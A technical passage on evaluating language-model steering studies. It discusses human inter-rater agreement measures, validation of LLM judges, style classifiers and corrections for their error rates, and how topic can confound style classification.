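Of the 296 outputs, 202 had one rater, 75 had two, 18 had three and one had four. The agreement figures in the next table therefore come from the 94 outputs with at least two raters. Gwet's AC2 measures agreement, corrected for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The last column gives Spearman correlations.

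| Rating | Exact agreement between people | Gwet's AC2 | Correlation between people and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |
| Instruction | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |

Raters agreed least on the concept rating, which matters most in a steering study. They gave the same score only a little more than half the time, probably in part because some concept labels were vague. One of the ten concepts was "terms associated with medical or scientific specifics", and it is hard to say whether a reply about healthy eating contains a little of that or a lot.

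Exact agreement is hard to interpret because some of it happens by chance. Two people who use three grades equally often and at random will agree a third of the time. If both give nearly everything a 2, they will agree far more often, even if neither reads the text.

The best-known correction is Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

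Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, label 100 steered replies as fluent or flawed.

| | Ben: fluent | Ben: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: fluent | 92 | 3 |
| Ana: flawed | 3 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 94 of 100 replies. But each calls 95 replies fluent, so if they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would still agree on about 90.5% of replies (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905). Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

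Now suppose that half the replies are flawed, and that Ana and Ben agree on 47 fluent replies and 47 flawed ones but still disagree on six. The expected agreement falls to 0.5, and kappa rises to 0.88. The raters agree equally often in both cases, but kappa is much lower when nearly all the labels are the same.

The low kappa is informative, although some researchers consider it a defect of the measure. In the first case, at least one rater called eight of the replies flawed, but both raters agreed on only two of those. If the ratings are meant to find text that steering has damaged, Ana and Ben are not finding it consistently.

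Gwet's coefficient estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of replies that the raters call fluent. In the first table this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the coefficient is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.93. In the balanced case it is 0.88, the same as kappa. AC2, the version for ordered grades, gives partial credit for near misses, so a 1 against a 2 counts as less of a disagreement than a 0 against a 2. This partial credit is why AC2 for the instruction rating, at 0.796, can be higher than the exact agreement of 67.4%, since a correction for chance alone can never raise the figure.

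Xenos and colleagues chose AC2 because people gave 77% of outputs the top grade for fluency, and they argue that the usual agreement statistics come out too low when ratings are this lopsided. That is a fair reason, but AC2 also makes the agreement look stronger. If ratings of the 94 outputs with several raters were as lopsided as those of the full set, 71.1% exact agreement would correspond to an ordinary kappa of only about 0.2. The raters agreed that most replies were fluent, but they probably agreed much less about which ones were not.

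### The ceiling on fluency

The human raters and the judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, used the fluency scale very differently. The raters gave 228 of the 296 outputs a 2, the top score, while the judge gave 175 of them a 1. So at least 107 outputs, more than a third, got a 2 from the raters and a 1 from the judge. On average, the raters scored fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did.

Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation of 0.194 to this difference in strictness. People overlooked small problems, such as a reply that stopped mid-sentence, and gave 228 outputs the top grade. This left little variation in the human grades and no order among the tied outputs for the judge to match.

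This can only be part of the explanation. Strictness does not lower a rank correlation, because taking a third of a point off every score leaves the order unchanged. The ties do lower it, and we can estimate by how much. For simplicity, we assume that the judge gave a 2 to all 121 outputs that did not get a 1, and that people gave a 1 to all 68 outputs that did not get a 2. If the judge never gave a 2 to an output that people had marked down, the correlation would be about 0.45. The actual figure is less than half that. The remaining gap must come from random variation in the ratings, most of which are from a single person, or from a difference of opinion about which replies are badly written.

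The same effect appears in other studies. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with 16 experts and found little difference to rank where both gave scores near the top. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, the correlation between human scores and the judge's was 0.81 for the Qwen model but only 0.50 for Llama, where steering had changed the replies less. The judge and the rubric were the same for both models, so a lower correlation can simply mean that the outputs were more alike.

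### Matching rankings from mismatched ratings

Despite these differences, people and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order. CCS came first on the composite score, which combines the three ratings, with 1.01 from both. Linear-AcT came second, with 0.50 from one and 0.66 from the other.

Two raters can rank methods the same way even when their individual ratings differ. In an invented example, a person and a judge each rate four outputs from method A and four from method B.

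| Method | Person's ratings | Judge's ratings | Person's mean | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The person and the judge disagree about every output, and the correlation between their eight pairs of ratings is zero. Yet both rate A one point higher than B on average, because their disagreements cancel out within each method.

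Xenos and colleagues had about 59 outputs for each method. If the random error in one rating has a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of an average of 59 ratings is 0.7 / √59, or about 0.09. This is small compared with CCS's lead over Linear-AcT, but it could easily reverse the order of two methods that differed by 0.1.

A judge's fondness for the way one method writes would not average out, however many outputs the researchers collected.

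Five methods can be ranked in 120 different orders, so two rankings are unlikely to match perfectly by chance, although a match is more likely if one method is an unsteered model that any sensible rater would put near the bottom. An imperfect match between so few systems is much weaker evidence. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared human and judge scores for five models and found correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 between the judge's coherence score and two of the human criteria, but neither was statistically significant. With only five systems, a rank correlation has to be perfect to pass the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

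Xenos and colleagues also compared the methods one instruction at a time. On the composite of the human ratings, CCS beat each of the other methods on 58% to 67% of instructions. The researchers calculated these figures from scores that different people had given, rather than asking anyone to choose between two replies. No rater saw two replies to the same instruction, so a reply could win because it had the more lenient rater. The three-point scale also produced many ties, between 35% and 65% on fluency and instruction. Showing both replies to the same person would have avoided the differences in leniency and broken many of the ties, though it would also have revealed that the replies came from different systems.

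Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the same steering vector can work on one input and fail on another, and that nobody can fully predict which will happen. Studying such failures requires reliable ratings of individual outputs, not just average scores. Reliable individual ratings are also needed when tuning a method on very few outputs. With the five outputs per steering strength that *AXBENCH* uses, a typical error of 0.7 per rating would still leave a typical error of about 0.3 in the average.

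### Human agreement as a limit on the judge

The results in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) contradict its claim that agreement between people is the practical ceiling for a judge. The claim rests on the idea that a judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with raters more than the raters agree with each other.

Three volunteers scored work that people had done with the help of AI on three tasks. For image generation, the average correlation between two volunteers was 0.39, while the judge correlated at 0.58 with the average of all three. The judge could do this because an average of three people contains less random error than one person's rating. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

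reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For image generation, this gives 3 × 0.387 / (1 + 2 × 0.387), or about 0.65. A judge with no random error could correlate with the average at up to 0.81, the square root of 0.65. The next table gives the same calculation for all three tasks, assuming that the volunteers are equally reliable and their errors are independent.

| Task | Correlation between two people | Highest possible correlation with the average of three | Judge's actual correlation |
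|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Writing outreach messages | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Inventing acronyms | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

For messages and acronyms, the judge's correlation with human ratings is far below the true limit, though only slightly below the correlation between two people. The volunteers did not agree much on these subjective tasks, but they agreed enough for a good judge to have scored far higher.

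The managerial study found the same advantage in averaging scores, using 16 experts. Its judge had a correlation of 0.73 with their average score, well above the typical correlation between two experts. But the judge scored lower, with a mean of 3.53 compared with the experts' 4.58, and came within one point of their average only 57.5% of the time. Correlation doesn't measure this gap, which would matter to anyone using a fixed pass mark, such as requiring at least a 4 for success.

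### Validating the AXBENCH judge

Wu and colleagues checked the *AXBENCH* judge against human ratings. Yang and colleagues, who use the same kind of judge in their benchmark, report that five people each scored 30 steered outputs from six methods on one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

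Yang and colleagues do not say whether 0.58 is the judge's average correlation with one person at a time or its correlation with the average of the five people, so it is unclear how good the result is. In the first case, the limit is √0.57, or about 0.75, and the judge agrees with the raters about as well as another person would. In the second, the formula above gives a reliability of 0.87 and a limit of 0.93, so the judge's correlation is well below that limit.

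The sample is also small, at 30 outputs. If each output counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.28 to 0.78. An even split across six methods would give five outputs per method, too few to check whether people would rank the methods as the judge does.

Yang and colleagues rely on this validation, but they changed several things that it depends on. In their concept prompt, a score of 1 is for concepts that are "not obvious or directly demonstrated", where the original prompt mentions minimal or awkward use. They also apply the judge to 23 methods instead of six and set its temperature to 0 instead of 1.0. The five raters did not test this version, although the lower temperature probably makes the judge more consistent and the new wording may be clearer.

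Here are the three validations of steering judges side by side.

| Study | People | Outputs | Agreement between people | Correlation between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, according to Yang and colleagues | 5 | 30 | Pearson 0.57 | Pearson 0.58 |
| *From Geometry to Behavior* | 15 | 90 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.64 | Spearman 0.66 |
| Xenos and colleagues, concept rating only | 23 | 296 | Gwet's AC2 0.51 | Spearman 0.55 |

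The studies use three different statistics for agreement between people, so we can't rank them by those figures. The correlations between human grades and the judge's are easier to compare, and they are surprisingly close. *From Geometry to Behavior* reports the highest correlation, under the most favourable conditions. It averages the human grades for each output before comparing them with the judge's, which removes some random error, and it includes literal replies, which people and the judge can easily agree to mark down. Averaging also avoids treating several grades of the same output as independent observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

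### Validation by a single person

Some papers validate their judge against only one annotator. Suppose one reports 94% agreement. Ana and Ben also agreed on 94% of replies, and their kappa was either 0.37 or 0.88, depending on how many replies were flawed. A reader can't tell which case applies without the full table of ratings. If the steering nearly always worked, a judge that answered "yes" every time could also reach 94%.

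Researchers also can't estimate how far people agree from a single annotator's ratings. The judge may have matched a widely shared view of the concept or just one person's habits, such as counting every passing mention as a success. If the annotator is one of the researchers and knows which outputs come from the new method, their hopes for it may also affect the ratings.

In the study by Xenos and colleagues, most outputs had a single rating, but the raters varied and nobody scored more than 18 outputs, so one person's habits could affect only a small part of the results. The researchers could use their 410 completed ratings to cover more outputs, which gives better averages for each method, or to rate fewer outputs several times, which gives better estimates of agreement. Having several raters for 94 of the outputs was a compromise between the two.

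### Repeating a human study

A result is reproducible if other researchers can repeat the study with new raters and reach much the same conclusion. The agreement figures above do not measure this directly, because they compare people who followed the same instructions in the same study. A new team might recruit raters differently. *From Geometry to Behavior* recruited them through the online recruitment platform Prolific, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used volunteers, and the managerial study used experts.

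Of the studies covered here, the two of *AXBENCH* ratings come closest to a replication. Xenos and colleagues used different raters, a different judge model and longer instructions. Their correlations of 0.55 for the concept and instruction ratings are close to the 0.58 that Yang and colleagues report for the original study, but their correlation for fluency was only 0.19. The original result is a single figure for all three ratings, so the correlation for one of them could have been similarly low.

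Changes in wording are a clearer threat, because a team that left out the extra guidance on misplaced concepts would probably get lower concept scores for the same outputs. Xenos and colleagues print the full text of their screens, the two gold items and the rule for excluding raters, so another team could at least ask the same questions.

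## Measuring style with a classifier

A steering experiment can produce tens of thousands of outputs, far more than the few hundred that people can rate. Researchers therefore usually measure style with a classifier, a model that sorts texts into a fixed set of styles.

### From labelled text to a percentage

Style accuracy is the share of steered outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style. To measure it, the researcher collects texts with known style labels, trains the classifier on most of them and runs it on the steered outputs. If the target is formal writing and the classifier labels 150 of 200 outputs as formal, the style accuracy is 75%.

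Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* to compare ways of steering the chat model Qwen-1.5-14B towards Shakespeare's English. A separate classifier built on BERT, a small language model for analysing text, sorted the replies into Shakespearean and ordinary. Vectors computed from positive and negative examples scored about 81%, and four other methods scored either 97.5% or 98.75%. Every score is a multiple of 1.25 points, which is what 80 outputs would produce, so the gap between the top two scores is probably a single reply.

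The term "style accuracy" is confusing because it describes the steered model rather than the classifier. A style accuracy of 98% means that the classifier judged 98% of the model's outputs to be in the target style. The classifier's own accuracy is measured separately on held-out text, which is labelled text that the researcher kept back from training. Shen and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy, so a reader can't tell how far to trust their style accuracy figures.

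For some styles, a simple rule can replace the classifier. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (Tsai, Oraby and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that writes replies for tasks such as finding a restaurant. Tsai and colleagues counted a reply as short if it had at most seven tokens, and as descriptive if it had more than two adjectives. Their fine-tuned model met the target 96.4% of the time for short replies but 19.6% for descriptive ones. Formality, sentiment and empathy have no such rule, so they trained a classifier for each, and the scores for those styles include the classifiers' mistakes.

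### Measuring how strong the style is

Pauli and colleagues object that a classifier needs labelled texts for every new style and that its label doesn't show how strong the style is. For example, Shen and colleagues print a reply about Nobel laureates that is mostly modern English, with a "Verily" at the start and a "doth" in the middle. If the classifier accepts this reply, it counts as much as one written entirely in Elizabethan prose.

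Before it picks a label, the classifier computes a probability for each style. Averaging the probabilities for the target style gives a finer score than counting labels, because an output with a probability of 0.99 for "formal" then counts for more than one with 0.55. But the probability reflects the classifier's confidence in the label and doesn't measure how formal the text is. A single "hereby" could push the probability close to 1 for a text that most people would call slightly formal.

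Researchers can also compare the classifier's probabilities for two texts to see how much the style changed. Style transfer studies compare the source sentence with its rewrite, and a steering study could compare the unsteered and steered replies to the same prompt. If the unsteered soup recipe gets 0.1 for formal and 0.9 for informal, and the steered recipe gets 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of formal has risen by 0.6.

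| Distance | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | How much probability has to move from one label to the other | 0.60 |
| KL divergence | The average log ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones, weighted by the new ones | 1.03 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | The average KL divergence of the old and new probabilities from their midpoint | 0.21 |

For example, the KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) = 1.03. It grows without limit as an old probability approaches zero, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. None of the three distances depends on the target style. If a text's probability of being formal starts at 0.5, a move to 0.9 gives the same distance as a move to 0.1, so the researcher also has to check the direction.

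Style embeddings need no labelled texts for the particular target style. A network turns each text into a long list of numbers, after training that pulls texts in the same style together and pushes other texts apart. The researcher embeds a sample of the target style and a steered output, and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

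The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The method suits attempts to imitate one person's writing because a short sample can define the target.

A judge model can grade style given only the style's name. Pauli and colleagues also propose a score that uses a language model's probabilities instead of a written verdict. The model reads the source sentence with each of three instructions: rewrite it in the target style, paraphrase it or repeat it. For each token of the actual rewrite, the score is its probability under the style instruction minus the larger of its probabilities under the other two. If "assistance" has a probability of 0.30 after a request for formal text, 0.05 after a request for a paraphrase and 0.01 after a request to repeat, its score is 0.25. The style score is the average over all tokens.

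### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

If a classifier's error rates are known, the researcher can estimate the true share of outputs in the target style. Sensitivity is the share of formal texts that the classifier labels formal, and specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly labels as not formal. Suppose tests on held-out text give a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. If the true share of formal outputs is t, the classifier will report

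observed share = 0.90 × t + 0.20 × (1 − t)

The second term is there because the classifier wrongly accepts 20% of the texts that aren't formal. Solving for t gives

t = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed share of 75% then implies a true share of (0.75 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or about 79%.

| | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Steered outputs | 75% | 79% |
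| Unsteered outputs | 25% | 7% |
| Gain from steering | 50 points | 71 points |

The baseline changes most because most of its 25% are false alarms. With these error rates, the classifier overstates the share of formal text when the true share is below 67% and understates it above that. The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by the denominator, here 0.70, so the classifier understates any improvement by 30%. Statisticians call this denominator Youden's J.

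The formula dates from 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a small calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled, and treat the human labels as correct. The variance of the corrected share is then approximately

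[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed share among n outputs, a is the sensitivity and b is the specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ texts in the target style and m₀ other texts.

Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 steered outputs, and people label 50 formal texts and 50 others for calibration. The corrected share of 79% then has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Running the classifier on a million outputs would reduce the margin only to about 10 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that more automatic labels shrink the first term, but the other two depend only on the human labels. The 71-point gain has a margin of about 15 points, so even the low end of its range is above the 50-point gain that the classifier measured.

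It also matters which texts people label. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of text. By this rule, people should label about twice as many formal texts as others among the steered outputs in this example. In the baseline, where false alarms matter most, they should label about four times as many texts that aren't formal as texts that are.

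Those 100 human labels might be more useful without the classifier. If people labelled 100 randomly chosen steered outputs and found 79 of them formal, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. The corrected classifier estimate would have a larger margin, however many outputs the classifier labelled. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 0.85 on both before calibration can beat direct labelling. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between replies from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they treat as an easier task.

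The correction saves human effort mainly when the same calibration set can be reused for many experiments, such as a comparison of 14 steering strengths. Reuse only works if the classifier's error rates stay the same across those experiments.

### When the error rates change

Steered text can differ from the text used to train and test a style classifier, and a change of source can have a large effect on the classifier's scores. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, tested style classifiers on held-out text from the original datasets and on a new set of 500 texts, half of them tweets. Five people labelled each new text. The table below gives F1 scores for a BERT classifier. F1 combines the rate of missed texts with the rate of false alarms, and a perfect classifier gets 100. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among the people who labelled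 the new texts.

| Style | F1 on original dataset | F1 on new texts | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.9 | 80.4 | 0.81 |
| Politeness | 68.9 | 60.0 | 0.75 |
| Formality | 89.4 | 37.3 | 0.48 |

Formality has both the largest drop and the lowest agreement, so unclear labels probably explain part of the drop. The new labels also included a neutral option for formality, while the original dataset had only formal and informal. Even so, using error rates from the original dataset to correct scores for the new texts would have given badly wrong results.

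Wrong error rates sometimes produce an impossible corrected share. If the classifier labels only 10% of outputs formal, a specificity of 0.80 gives a corrected share of −14%. Unless the sample is very small, the specificity on these outputs must be higher than 0.80. But wrong error rates can just as easily produce a plausible share, so a plausible result doesn't show that the rates are right.

Comparisons between methods are especially vulnerable to differences in the classifier's error rates. Suppose methods A and B both produce formal text exactly half the time. On A's outputs the classifier has its usual sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80, so it labels 55% of them formal. B's formal sentences are less typical, so sensitivity falls to 0.70, while specificity rises to 0.90, and the classifier labels 40% of B's outputs formal. If the researcher corrects both scores with A's error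 rates, A gets 50% and B gets 29%, so the correction widens the false gap from 15 points to 21.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real data. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions more accurately than Qwen 2.5 7B, by 4.8 percentage points. The raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed Qwen's false lead, but the confidence interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

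Fiedler got better results with PPI++, a method that starts from human labels for a sample of each model's own outputs and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (judge's share in all outputs − judge's share in sample)

For example, people might label 80 of 100 sampled outputs as formal, while a classifier labels 78% of the same sample and 75% of the full set as formal. The full set therefore seems slightly less formal than the sample. With a weight λ of 0.6, the estimate for the full set is 0.80 + 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.78), or about 78%. The weight shrinks towards zero for a poor classifier, so the estimate stays close to the human one.

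In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. It also has a weakness that the Rogan–Gladen formula avoids. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference, the approach behind PPI++, gives biased estimates when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the full set. A steering study that uses it should therefore have people label a random sample of each method's outputs, preferably at each steering strength, because stronger steering changes the text.

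### Agreement with human ratings

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these measures with human ratings. The texts were rewrites by GPT-3.5, two open language models and several older fine-tuned models. Some rewrites reversed the sentiment of a sentence in English, Hindi or Bengali, and others removed toxic language in English or Hindi. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings of style.

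| Measure | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Detoxification, English | Detoxification, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier label | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4, graded | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
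| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Classifier confidence barely improves on the plain label, presumably because both come from the same classifier and share its mistakes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does better in every column. But for English sentiment, its Spearman correlation is 0.40, against 0.49 for the label, so its advantage there depends on which statistic is used.

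GPT-4 matches the human grades far better than anything else does, even when it can answer only yes or no, so its advantage over the classifier can't come mainly from a finer scale. This result doesn't extend to judge models in general, since the small Llama model's grades are almost unrelated to the human ones.

Pauli and colleagues tested style measures on six sets of rewrites, but only measures that need no training data, so their results can't show whether judges work better than classifiers. Their judge, Llama 3 70B, had correlations with human ratings that ranged from 0.25, for making arguments more appropriate, to 0.63, on their own test set. Their probability-based score, computed with an 8B model, had correlations from 0.02 to 0.57 and did better than the judge on two of the six sets. On sentiment, the judge's correlation was 0.46, half the 0.92 that GPT-4 reached for English in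 the other study. The two studies used different judges, rewrites and raters, so the gap could have several causes.

Pauli and colleagues found that the choice of test texts can reverse the ranking of two measures of content preservation. On ordinary system outputs, BERTScore, which compares texts through word embeddings, had an average correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 for the Llama judge. They then built 500 rewrites in which nearly all the style changes succeeded. Some made a large style change and kept the content, while others stayed close to the original wording but contained a deliberate error. On these rewrites, BERTScore's correlation fell to 0.11 and the judge's rose to 0.82. The ordinary outputs probably made BERTScore look more accurate than it was, because successful rewrites tended to resemble their sources. A style measure validated on easy outputs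 could fail in the same way.

Classifier scores can also rank methods differently than human ratings do. Tsai and colleagues compared fine-tuning with guided decoding and had three people rate each of 40 outputs per style from 1 to 5.

| Target style | Classifier, fine-tuning | Classifier, guided decoding | People, fine-tuning | People, guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 70.0% | 42.5% | 3.88 | 3.95 |
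| Negative | 7.5% | 25.0% | 2.78 | 2.86 |
| Positive | 17.5% | 65.0% | 3.48 | 3.42 |

The classifier scores for positive sentiment differed by 47.5 points, but people saw almost no difference. One likely reason is that the same classifier guided the decoding, so the method was optimising the score used to test it. That can't explain the result for formal replies, where guided decoding scored much lower than fine-tuning but people again rated the two about equally. There, the classifier may have had different error rates for the two methods, as in the example of A and B.

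### Telling apart two texts from the same model

Steering studies often have to compare two outputs from the same model and prompt. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well style measures work on such pairs. Each of its 636 test cases has a reference text by one author and two candidates, and the measure must pick the candidate closer in style to the reference. The cases come from eight kinds of writing, including emails, song lyrics, news and short stories.

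In the easiest version, one candidate is by the same author and the other is a different kind of writing by someone else. In a harder version, both candidates are the same kind of writing by different authors. In the hardest, a model wrote both candidates from the same request but was given a sample of the author's writing for only one. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Different kinds of writing | Different authors | Same model |
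|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 80.3% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| StyleDistance (style embedding) | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| o4-mini (judge) | 91.7% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 15.7% | 26.3% | 41.8% |

BLEU and ROUGE-2 did surprisingly well, and on model-written text GPT-4.1's lead over them was not statistically significant. Jangra and colleagues suggest that these measures work better on longer texts than on the single sentences used in earlier studies, and they found lower scores in domains with short references. They also mention that the generating model's pretraining corpus may have included the authors' texts, which could have added shared phrases. Authors who return to the same subjects would also repeat the same words, whatever their style.

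From the easiest version to the hardest, accuracy fell by an average of 38.3% for the two style embeddings, 26.7% for the word-overlap measures and 11.3% for the judges. The judges' average is misleadingly small because it includes weak models whose accuracy started below chance and had little room to fall. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 29% and o4-mini's by 35%. The weak judges scored below 50% partly because they could answer "both" or "none". When Llama had to choose one candidate, its average accuracy rose to about 51%, no better than guessing.

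The embeddings may drop more because they are trained to separate texts with clearly different styles, while two replies from one model share that model's stylistic patterns. With StyleDistance, the two candidates' similarities to the reference differed by an average of 0.19 in the easiest version and only 0.01 in the hardest.

Weaknesses in the measures may not fully explain the low scores in the hardest version. The test counts the candidate written with the author's sample as correct, even if the model failed to imitate the author's style. Jangra and colleagues found that generated replies often missed habits such as unusual capitalisation and slang. In a small separate study, people agreed with one another on style 64% of the time, compared with 78% for content.

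Combining measures that need little compute improved accuracy. A majority vote among BLEU, two versions of ROUGE and two style embeddings was right 68.2% of the time on model-written text, about the same as GPT-4.1. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best combination using the same test cases. There is still good reason to expect a vote to help, because StyleDistance and one of the ROUGE measures disagreed on 35% of cases when the candidates had different authors, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

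## When style classifiers reward the wrong thing

When texts in different styles also differ in topic, a style classifier can predict the style from the topic. Held-out text from the same source has the same pattern, so the usual accuracy test doesn't reveal this shortcut.

### Topic mistaken for style

Liu and colleagues measured the size of this effect with English translations of the Bible, which are parallel texts with the same content in different wording. They split the translations into five-verse passages and trained a RoBERTa-large classifier to recognise which translation a passage came from. They controlled how well the content predicted the translation by choosing which passages to give the classifier from each translation.

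Their overlap parameter α expresses this as a number:

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

S is the style label (here, the translation) and C is the passage. H(S) is the uncertainty about the label before the passage is known, and the mutual information, I(C;S), is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. α is 0 if each passage appears in only one translation, because the passage then determines the label, and 1 if every passage appears in all translations, because knowing the passage then doesn't help predict the label.

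For example, two translations might have ten passages each, with four passages in both and six found only in each, for a total of 20 texts. Before we know the passage, both labels are equally likely, so H(S) is 1 bit. Knowing the passage leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label for the eight texts from shared passages and none for the other 12. The average remaining uncertainty is 8/20, or 0.4 bits, so I(C;S) is 0.6 bits and α is 0.4.

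The next table gives results for two translations. The middle column shows how well each classifier does on texts with the same α as its training data, and the last column shows how well it does on texts whose content gives no clue to the style.

| α in training | Accuracy on matched texts | Accuracy with no content clues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
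| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained with no shared content has the highest accuracy on matched texts, so a researcher who compared the classifiers only on those texts would pick it. It is the worst of them, though, because without content clues it does little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier trained on fully shared content scores between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap.

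None of the test passages appeared in the training data, so the first classifier can't have just memorised which passage went with which translation. The likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages in order. Each translation would then cover its own stretch of the Bible, with its own names and stories, which would also appear in nearby test passages.

If this is right, α doesn't fully determine how strong the shortcut is. If the unshared passages had alternated between the translations, α would still be 0, but the topic would reveal much less about an unseen passage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that α counts two passages as either identical or different, regardless of how closely they are related.

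They also took the 256 numbers that each classifier computes for a passage just before it picks a label, and tried to use them to find the same passage in another translation. This worked more than 70% of the time for the classifier with no shared content, and less than 10% of the time for the one with fully shared content. Both classifiers retained a lot of information about content early in training, but only the second gradually lost it.

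The study covers one classifier architecture and one unusual kind of text. The researchers also excluded translations that were too easy to recognise, such as very archaic or simplified ones. The remaining differences in style are subtle, which makes a classifier more likely to rely on content. A classifier that separates Shakespeare from modern English might depend less on topic.

### Controlling for topic

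A classifier that relies on content instead of style can reverse the result of a steering experiment. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on San Francisco guidebooks and ordinary recipes, then uses it to score soup recipes steered towards guidebook style. One method adds mentions of cable cars and the Golden Gate Bridge to plain recipe prose. Another describes the soup in guidebook prose but never mentions the city. The classifier may accept the first method's text and reject the second's, although only the second method changed the style.

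Parallel data addresses this problem directly. For formality, *STEER* (Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) used a public corpus of answers from the Yahoo Answers forum that has formal and informal versions of the same content. Most styles have no such corpus, so a researcher would have to get people or a model to rewrite each text. The Bible results suggest that the content doesn't always have to match completely, because with two translations, 80% shared content worked as well as 100%. With five translations, though, accuracy without content clues rose from 76.3% at 80% shared content to 79.2% at 100%.

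Topic-matched controls take less work when the classifier already exists. The researcher asks the unsteered model to write in its ordinary style about the topics in the steered outputs, then runs the classifier on the results. Suppose style accuracy is 10% for ordinary unsteered replies, 70% for steered replies and 55% for the controls. Topic alone could then explain 45 of the 60 percentage points gained.

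### Optimising for the classifier's score

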